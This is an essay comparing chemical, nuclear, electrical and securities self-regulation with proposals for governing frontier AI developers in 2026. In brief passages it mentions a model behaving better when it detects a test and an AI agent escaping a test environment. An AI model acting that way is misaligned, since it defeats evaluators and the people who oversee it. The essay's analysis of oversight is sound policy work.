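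King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes a program whose members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to adopt these practices but did not set targets for the results. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much, and might comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so.

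King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using a federal database to which plants must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. If similar plants typically emitted 1,000 weighted pounds a year, one that emitted 1,300 counted as dirty, even if a much larger plant emitted more.

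Companies that were dirtier than expected were more likely to join Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so their study is better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. The chemical industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and its trade association could have credited Responsible Care for this if there had been no non-members to compare with.

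Companies chose whether to join the programme, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. A company struggling to control its pollution might have joined to get help, which would have made the programme look bad. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to remove this bias. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Pressure from regulators in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme, although nothing in Louisiana had changed. The study used such outside influences to estimate how membership itself affected a plant.

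One study found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, enough to cancel about four years of the average improvement in the sample. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it easier for a company to clean up its others. That may not be quite true, but the estimate makes it hard to argue that the programme worked.

The same two researchers found better results for accidents. Their main estimate, in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), is that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. A second method gave a much smaller reduction, of 0.66 accidents. Self-interest could explain why members did better on accidents than on pollution, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while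 routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

Two studies found no clear benefit from adding independent checks to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, although many critics had thought such checks would fix it. The programme's representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes, and certification by outside auditors became compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents.

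The auditors may have made little difference because they certified a company's management system, which can be well run even if its goals are modest. The law had also come to require most of what the codes did. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, 87 percent of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25 percent did by 2002. The White House accord could have the same weakness as the certificates, since it requires an external auditor but sets no safety level for the auditor to check.

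### Nuclear power: inspection by other operators

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, the nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. The utilities shared a reputation, and they also had a financial reason to worry about one another's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every operator helps pay for a large accident at any plant, and the commentator Devanney argues that this had made the utilities "the effective insurers of each other".

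The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. It described an inspection of each site every two years:

1. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site. A third of them are permanent INPO inspectors, and the rest are on loan from the industry. None of the people who join for a single inspection may work for the utility that owns the plant.
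2. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.
3. Once a year, INPO's president meets the utilities' chief executives in private and reveals every grade. An executive whose site got a 4 must explain why on the spot.
4. The utilities' mutual insurer sees the grades and charges less for sites with the best ones.

A utility that left the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would probably lose its insurance, so membership is largely compulsory in practice. INPO can also suspend a member, although it had never needed to, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

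INPO's toughest case shows how much it depended on the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and held meetings, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The reactors stopped only when the NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. When the owner proposed a plan for reopening, a panel convened by INPO condemned it. INPO's expertise made the criticism hard to dismiss, and several top executives lost their jobs.

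INPO reported that a typical nuclear plant in the early 1980s ran at 63 percent of capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median was above 91 percent, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees treats INPO as a success for self-regulation.

It is less clear how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Researchers could compare members with non-members in the chemical industry, but every nuclear utility joined INPO. NEI, the industry's lobby group, credits the utilities and the NRC as well as INPO in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). Utilities also had a financial incentive to improve. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive quoted in Camacho's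 *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026). An AI developer doesn't save a comparable amount when its model refuses to help with a virus.

Regular inspections missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which may make plant staff more candid but prevents the public from judging how thorough the inspectors are. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently, and has asked whether relying on the industry's money makes INPO less impartial.

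INPO must now deal with newcomers that never experienced Three Mile Island. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. The NRC was also planning fewer inspections of power plants, and its chair justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If both trends continue, the least experienced companies could face less scrutiny from both INPO and the NRC.

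### Electrical goods: Underwriters Laboratories

Electric lighting was new and caused many fires when Chicago hosted the World's Fair in 1893. Fire insurers sent an engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring. The following year, with their support, he opened a small testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

A manufacturer pays UL to test a sample of its product against a published standard. If the sample passes, the manufacturer may put UL's mark on the product, and UL's inspectors make unannounced visits to the factory to check that the product still matches the sample. UL can withdraw the mark if it doesn't.

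No general federal law requires a UL mark on a household lamp, but many retailers won't sell a lamp without a mark from UL or a similar laboratory. Local building codes often require certified wiring and equipment, and federal rules require certification for much of the electrical equipment in workplaces. A manufacturer that skips certification therefore gives up a large part of the market.

UL's overall effect is difficult to measure, because wiring, fire codes and appliances all improved over the same century. The system is easier to see at work in a recent case, in which the private laboratory wrote a test within months and a federal regulator gave manufacturers a strong reason to pass it. In late 2015, the batteries in hoverboards, a popular kind of electric scooter, began catching fire. Amazon demanded proof of safety from sellers, and UL began certifying hoverboards to a new standard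 in February 2016. That month, the Consumer Product Safety Commission warned companies that it might seize or recall boards that didn't meet the standard. In July, companies recalled about 500,000 boards.

UL could write the test quickly because everyone agreed on what counted as a failure. It can also test a battery under conditions much like those in a customer's home. With AI sabotage, it is harder to agree on what counts as a failure and to test a model under conditions like those of real use.

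A dishonest manufacturer can still cheat. Federal Pacific Electric sold millions of circuit breakers with UL's mark, but in 1980 its new owner disclosed that Federal Pacific had used deceptive practices to get the certification. An AI developer could similarly give an evaluator a more cautious version of its model than the one it sells. A model might even mislead the evaluator without its developer's help, by behaving better when it detects a test.

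### Securities: a private regulator with legal powers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for Hassabis's proposal, has the most legal power of the four bodies. In 1938, Congress allowed associations of stockbrokers to regulate their own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One of these associations, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm in 2007 to form FINRA.

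Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion effectively puts a firm out of business. FINRA examines its members, fines them and can ban individual brokers from the industry. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and a broker can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

These powers didn't always make FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, vigilant. In 1994, two outside economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, published a study that used public data on share prices from NASDAQ, the market the NASD ran. Dealers there could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares they almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. In 1996, the SEC found that the NASD had failed to police the dealers. The SEC had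 the power to make the NASD change, and the NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years.

The evidence on individual brokers is mixed too. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7 percent had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of the advisers who misbehaved lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely to misbehave as the average adviser. The study shows that many employers will hire people whom a stricter system might have excluded, but it can't show how many more offences there would have been without FINRA.

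A voluntary programme in the same industry did much worse. In 2004, the SEC let the largest investment banks assess many of their own risks. According to the oil spill commission, the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". By then, banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them.

### When do companies keep a promise to police themselves?

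*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) compared individual American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to finding and reporting their own violations, and these plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored both them and their competitors.

Plants that made the commitment under an explicit threat of penalties, however, were less likely to keep it. Managers who volunteer may be more interested in finding problems than those who are trying to avoid a fine. Regular inspections therefore seem more useful than warning a particular company just before it makes a promise.

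Plants with a poor record were also much less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". If AI developers behave similarly, voluntary testing will work best at the companies that already test carefully. xAI, which released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, would need more outside checking than a company that had kept to its limits. The White House accord, however, asks all six signatories for the same checks.

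### Does frontier AI meet the conditions for success?

Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Michael Lenox, later described what effective programmes have in common in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. They have outside pressure to discipline members, impartial evaluation, and a way to change their rules. The four industries suggest a more detailed comparison:

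| Programme | Can outsiders measure results? | Can it keep a company out of the market? | Do members bear the cost of one another's failures? | Which public authority backs it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Yes, from federal emissions data | No | Through reputation | None enforces its codes |
| INPO | Partly; its grades are secret | Nearly, through insurance | Yes, by law and through reputation | NRC |
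| UL | Partly, from fires and recalls | Often, through retailers and building codes | Very little | Building inspectors and federal safety agencies |
| FINRA | Partly, from disciplinary records | Yes | Partly, through a fund for customers of failed brokers | SEC |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Rarely | No | Through reputation | EU AI Office and US states; no federal licence |

**Measurable performance.** King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because federal law made every large plant report its emissions, and they noted that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent database, and test scores depend heavily on who runs the test. Although no one can count catastrophes that have never happened, some failures are easy to count. Like a reactor's emergency shutdown, an AI agent's escape from a test environment is an early warning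 that can occur many times without a disaster. If every developer had to report escapes under the same definition, outsiders could see who was improving. California's allegation that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents suggests that voluntary reports won't be enough.

**Power to exclude.** OpenAI could leave the accord, or the planned standards body, and keep selling its models. King and Lenox pointed out that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another, so a trade association can't easily fix this by itself. Retailers made UL's mark matter, and the large cloud companies could do the same by refusing to host models that hadn't passed certain tests. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI or invest in companies that do, so they would be excluding their own products or partners. Insurers gave INPO much of its influence, but they would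 probably have less influence over frontier developers, which already operate with little insurance.

AI developers most resemble nuclear utilities in their exposure to one another's accidents. Anthropic told investors that an accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry, much as utilities feared after Three Mile Island. But AI developers have no shared obligation to pay for one another's accidents, and they compete far more intensely than utilities did. Most American utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so one could teach another how to run a reactor safely without losing customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic's systems would learn valuable secrets. A federal official raised a similar objection to a version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for offshore drilling. Developers could send independent inspectors instead,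 but would lose some of the expertise that makes INPO's teams effective.

Self-regulation also depends on how many companies take part. When INPO began, every operator in its industry was willing to join. The planned AI body is not expected to cover Meta or many open-source developers at first. Some developers are also outside the United States, and an American backlash might barely hurt a Chinese company, or might even bring it customers.

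The oil spill commission gives an example of what can happen when self-regulation has no credible public authority behind it. Electric utilities opposed rules on toxic coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off regulating. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

A public authority also needs standards that the industry's lobbyists haven't weakened. The oil industry's American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the safety standards that federal regulators adopted, while lobbying against stricter rules. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". INPO avoids this conflict by doing no lobbying or publicity for nuclear power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all lobby on AI legislation, so the body they are planning would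 need staff and money that their policy departments can't control.

The European AI Office comes closest to the NRC's position because it can have a model withdrawn from the market, a power it has had only since August 2026. In the United States, state attorneys general can sue a developer after an accident, but no federal agency has clear legal power to order a dangerous model offline the way the NRC closed Peach Bottom.

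## Can voluntary practice replace binding standards?

People disagree about whether a US agency should have the power to order a dangerous model offline. The Trump administration thinks the companies can police themselves. Some researchers would use insurance, government purchasing and tax credits to make safety profitable. Others, including the head of one of the companies that would be regulated, want rules with penalties.

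### The case for leaving it to the companies

On the day six companies signed the White House accord, President Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen. According to Duball, he told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. On this view, a model's developers know best how it might fail, and officials who wrote compulsory tests would probably choose the wrong ones.

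Speed is a better argument for voluntary practice. The accord took about a week from first idea to signatures, and the companies are due to hire their auditors by the end of the year. The audits that Illinois requires don't begin until 2028. The FRONTIER Act is still pending in the House of Representatives, and even if Congress passed it tomorrow, developers would have a year to hire their first auditor.

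A bad rule can also do lasting damage. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act, whose full reviews have sometimes taken more than four or five years and delayed clean-energy projects. Wildeford adds that the law already covers many crimes committed with AI. When a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting, regulators fined the consultant $6 million under a 1991 law on robocalls.

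Some supporters of self-regulation have reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but said that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

Trump's point about complexity also weakens his own position, because if outsiders can't examine the models, they can't tell whether self-policing works either. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest that outsiders can learn a great deal when a company lets them in, so access seems to be the main obstacle.

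The American system is also less voluntary than it looks. In its commentary on an earlier House draft, LawAI, a legal research institute, objected that the government was relying on "potentially legally questionable authorities" not designed for frontier AI, and that the affected company had no due process. In June, export restrictions led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers. A developer might well prefer a statute with known tests and a right of appeal.

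### Making safety pay

Tomei and colleagues argue for four market mechanisms. Insurance puts a price on risk, audits reveal it, purchasing standards spread good practice, and investors' due diligence directs money to safer companies. These mechanisms largely enforce themselves, since a buyer doesn't need a court to turn down a contract. For example, when insurers raised prices for commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, owners installed new roofs to get better terms.

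For the largest losses, Tomei and colleagues suggest *catastrophe bonds*. Investors put up money and earn interest, but if a disaster specified in advance happens, the insurer keeps the money to pay claims. If the contract defines the disaster poorly, the bond may pay out too little or nothing. For example, if someone used AI to make a pathogen and nobody could prove which model had helped, a bond tied to one developer's model might never pay out.

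Tomei and colleagues want standardised disclosures so that insurers and investors can compare companies. They expect policymakers to help create these disclosures, so their proposal needs some government action, though much less than a licensing system would. They do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

Arbel calls a related approach "catalytic regulation", meaning that the government rewards safety instead of punishing its absence. It could offer tax credits for safety research, tax breaks to customers who buy certified systems, preference in federal purchasing, and a presidential medal. Such incentives are easier to pass because no senator has to argue for restricting American companies. Arbel models the approach on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which offered tax credits for research on rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit drew more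 of it to rare diseases, and hundreds of new treatments won approval.

In the earlier example of a $40 million test, running the test cost only $10 million, and delay cost the other $30 million. Even if a research credit refunded the whole $10 million, the company would only break even, because it stood to gain just $30 million. The credit doesn't cover delay, which competition makes the larger expense. A tax break for customers could do more. If a developer had $1 billion in annual sales, a 10 percent credit for buying certified systems would be worth $100 million a year, and the developer could keep some of that by charging more.

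Arbel's evidence on prestige is weaker. Workplaces in a voluntary federal safety programme have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages, but workplaces that are already safe are more likely to apply and qualify. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also looked successful until researchers compared its members with similar companies outside it.

Government purchasing can strengthen or weaken voluntary standards. The Pentagon, for example, dropped Anthropic for insisting on limits. Arbel concedes that rewards alone may not get every company to adopt high standards. Those rewards could still pay for the research and testing methods that a later law would need.

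### The case for binding rules

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" could reduce the harm from AI. He argues, as Duball quotes him, that the American people bear the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Harm to people outside a company remains a problem even when the company has good intentions.

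In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and other groups called for the government to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They also asked for compulsory independent audits and a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further.

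Dario Amodei of Anthropic is a less obvious supporter of regulation, because he has more faith in market pressure than most. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies pull others along. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

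Amodei still wants a law, and Anthropic's conduct helps explain why. The company waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, while Amodei wants everyone to wait 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors to keep up with competitors. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and says it will extend its training delay if safety work is unfinished in January. But according to Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

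A company can sincerely want a rule that it wouldn't follow alone. Suppose a 75-day wait would cost a developer $5 billion if its rivals didn't wait, but $500 million if they all did. A developer that valued the added safety at $1 billion would not wait alone, but would support a law requiring everyone to wait. Good character doesn't change this calculation much, though a very safety-minded developer would value the wait more highly.

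The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposed a compromise in *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) that would keep the accord but add binding enforcement or federal oversight.

### Four tests for choosing between lawsuits and regulation

Steven Shavell, whose work on companies that can't pay for the damage they do came up earlier, offered a way to settle such arguments case by case. His 1984 article *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* asks when society should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it should set rules beforehand. It depends on four things:

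1. **Knowledge.** If the company understands the risk better than a regulator does, liability lets it choose its own precautions.
2. **Ability to pay.** If the harm could exceed what the company owns, liability deters it too little.
3. **Escape from suit.** Liability also fails if victims can't identify who hurt them, or if each loses too little to sue.
4. **Administrative cost.** Courts mostly cost money when something goes wrong, while regulators have to check companies that would never have caused an accident.

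Voluntary testing gets much of its force from possible lawsuits and lost customers, so these tests also suggest where it can work. They give different answers for three kinds of harm:

| Test | Faulty customer-service bot | Self-harm linked to a chatbot | Catastrophe caused by a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | The business using the bot | The developer has the conversations; clinicians know what a good answer is | The developer knows the model; governments may know more about weapons |
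| Can the injurer pay? | Yes | Usually, but perhaps not a start-up | No |
| Can it escape suit? | Often, but its customers notice | Often | Quite possibly |
| What costs less to run? | Lawsuits | Simple rules for all, lawsuits for the rest | Regulation, since there are few developers |
| Best fit | Liability and the market | Both | Regulation, backed by liability |

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a grieving customer about C$812 because its chatbot had given the customer wrong information about a fare discount. The airline knew its own fare rules and could easily afford the payment. Few people would bother to claim so little, but a business whose bot keeps misleading customers will hear complaints and lose some of those customers. Assigning a government inspector to every such bot would cost far more than the mistakes.

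The question is harder to answer for self-harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Only the company could have known this, which favours letting it design the safeguards. But only a handful of families have sued, and many parents never see the conversations. A legal minimum, such as referring users in danger to a helpline, costs little and applies even to companies that no one has sued yet. Courts can deal with companies that meet the minimum but ignore a danger they know about.

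Liability gives a company far too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a pandemic made with a model's help does $10 trillion of damage, the developer could pay at most $2 trillion, and there is a 5 percent chance that anyone proves the model's role. The developer's expected payment is $100 billion, or one percent of the harm. A precaution that lowers the chance of the pandemic by one percentage point is therefore worth $100 billion to society but only $1 billion to the developer. The developer would still run a $40 million test that achieved this reduction, but it would reject a $5 billion halt in training that did the same, although society would gain twenty times what the halt cost. Voluntary practice is therefore most likely to fail when safety requires an expensive delay.

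The best argument against regulating frontier models is still that officials understand them less well than developers do. A law can reduce this problem by putting evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei proposes, so legislators need not wait until officials can write every test themselves.

Shavell thought society should often use liability and regulation together. He also argued that complying with a regulation should not fully protect a company from lawsuits, because no company would then do more than the regulation required. The same objection applies to bills that would shield certified AI developers from injury claims.

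### How a company's practice becomes law

Wildeford describes a common path in which individual companies adopt safety policies, groups of companies and governments agree on shared promises, and the practices that work become industry custom. If too many companies ignore the custom, a legislature can make it compulsory. Early airlines followed voluntary technical standards that later became the basis of federal aviation rules.

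AI safety frameworks quickly went from a voluntary practice to a legal requirement. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and less than two and a half years later California's SB 53 required large developers to have one.

Europe passed the law first and left the details to the Code of Practice. Experts drafted the code, drawing on companies' existing methods, and asked signatories to write a safety framework and report on each model. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, but it must then show the regulator in some other way that it complies with the law.

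A company's test results can prompt legislation too. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support a House bill on frontier AI, according to LawAI. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support a bill that overrode state AI laws.

When legislators copy existing practice into law, they tend to get rules that most companies already meet. Companies may also respond by promising less, as Anthropic did in its thin compliance document for California.

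Voluntary promises can also give politicians a reason to wait. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap. The White House task force is due to report around 1 February 2027, so members of Congress can say they want to see its findings first. In Britain, a parliamentary committee asked for an AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first.

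It is hard to say how much the accord has delayed federal legislation, because Congress had failed for years to pass a frontier AI law before anyone signed the accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave other reasons for the delay, telling reporters that agreement had been "elusive" and that new technology had made an earlier House report obsolete. In the states, voluntary frameworks seem to have sped up legislation by giving lawmakers a text to work from.

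### The proposals in early December 2026

| Proposal | Who would check developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department, and yearly compliance auditors | Introduced in the House on 23 July; pending |
| Bill circulated by Anthropic | Outside evaluators, who would need no licence | Draft; Anthropic has said it will rewrite part of it |
| Amodei's November plan | The government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the companies | An outline, with no bill text |
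| Britain's "Manchester Compact" | Independent checkers, with details still open | Britain will seek agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20 |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, divides companies by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it did. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards were good enough.

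The bill goes further than California's law because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. It also gives the verification organisations a reason to be strict. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This resembles the "vigilant incentives" that Bova and colleagues favoured, which penalise a private regulator for the problems it misses.

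The bill's standard for safeguards is less reassuring. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a developer plausibly expects $2 trillion of benefits from a model with a 10 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, so on a literal reading the safeguards are acceptable. Most people would probably want a stricter limit on a 10 percent chance of disaster, whatever the benefits.

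LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went first to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. If it does pass, it will need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

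Anthropic's position has shifted during the year. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* stated that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law that met certain conditions. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic later called "not precise enough". Safety advocates considered the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

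Amodei's plan, published six weeks later, is much stricter. In Parekh's summary, developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, and report serious incidents. Testers could block training as well as release. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do inside large banks. The law would impose the waiting period before a much more capable model could help build the next one, and would stop companies from training or deploying models whose safeguards were too weak for their abilities. States could add stricter rules.

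The plan answers Shavell's concern about knowledge better than the others do, because officials would learn from people with daily access. But it is only an essay, and the October bill shows how much can change when a company's lawyers turn its principles into legal text.

Britain's proposal, a compact among G20 members, is the vaguest. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. If G20 members agree only on principles, the compact will be another set of voluntary commitments, this time by governments.

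### Is regulation a way to shut out rivals?

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gets the rules or the regulator to serve its own interests. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had used the term for Amodei's November plan. Amodei had already acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to such accusations.

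When regulation protects large companies from competition, it usually does so through compliance costs. Suppose writing a framework, hiring auditors and answering regulators costs $15 million over three years. That is 0.3 percent of $5 billion in revenue but 30 percent of $50 million, so a large developer might accept the cost to get rid of small competitors. The FRONTIER Act limits this danger because it exempts start-ups and defines a "large" company as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. For the smallest such company, $15 million is 1.5 percent of its AI spending.

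Capture could also make the rules too weak, which seems the more serious danger here. The largest developers have excellent access to legislators. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders and the House draft came out. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says that draft could have overridden all three state laws on frontier developers. OpenAI later backed the FRONTIER Act. None of this proves that OpenAI wrote the terms, and a company may support a good law for selfish reasons.

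One clause of the FRONTIER Act would make later regulatory capture easier. It would let the Commerce Department raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Companies could therefore lobby for higher thresholds that would exempt them, but the department could not extend the law to a small company that had learned to build a dangerous model cheaply.

Sacks's charge fits Amodei's plan less well than it fits a licensing system for everyone, because the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier and its waiting period would slow Anthropic down. But who benefits depends largely on which models the rule covers. A rule that delayed every new model equally would help whoever was ahead when it started, but companies trying to catch up would benefit if it applied only to models beyond the current frontier.

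### What binding rules can't guarantee

A law with small penalties may change little. Under California's act, a developer that promised a $40 million test and skipped it would risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Skipping the test would be cheaper than running it, unless the state counted many violations or the news drove customers away. Europe's fines are far larger, but the AI Office prefers to start by talking with companies.

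Companies can also obey a rule without becoming safer. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise". To prevent this, Bogen wants common measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what evaluators find. The White House accord contains no such duty to the public, but a law could omit it too.

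Rules for AI become outdated quickly. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in March 2027, the first detailed requirements would be due that September and the first frameworks in March 2028. By comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in about three months. To keep up with new models, the bill would require a yearly review of the framework rules and the withdrawal of a verifier's licence if its methods become obsolete. This would work better than writing tests into the statute, provided the department can hire people who notice when a method has stopped working.

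A country's laws can influence foreign developers that want to sell there. Arbel points out that Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits. Such laws have much less effect on a model that a foreign company uses only at home, or one whose weights anyone can download.

The same constraint applies to a speed limit. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. Three 75-day waits in a year would total more than seven months. Developers would lose less time than that because they could continue other research during each wait, but a long series of waits might still use up much of the lead.

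Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland's group at the AI Futures Project wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate that agreement.

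Governments have at least accepted that the problem crosses borders. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 10 November, states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. Elon Musk has suggested starting without a treaty, by having the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. Rivals would have good reason to look hard for faults, but each developer would have to let competitors examine its unreleased models.
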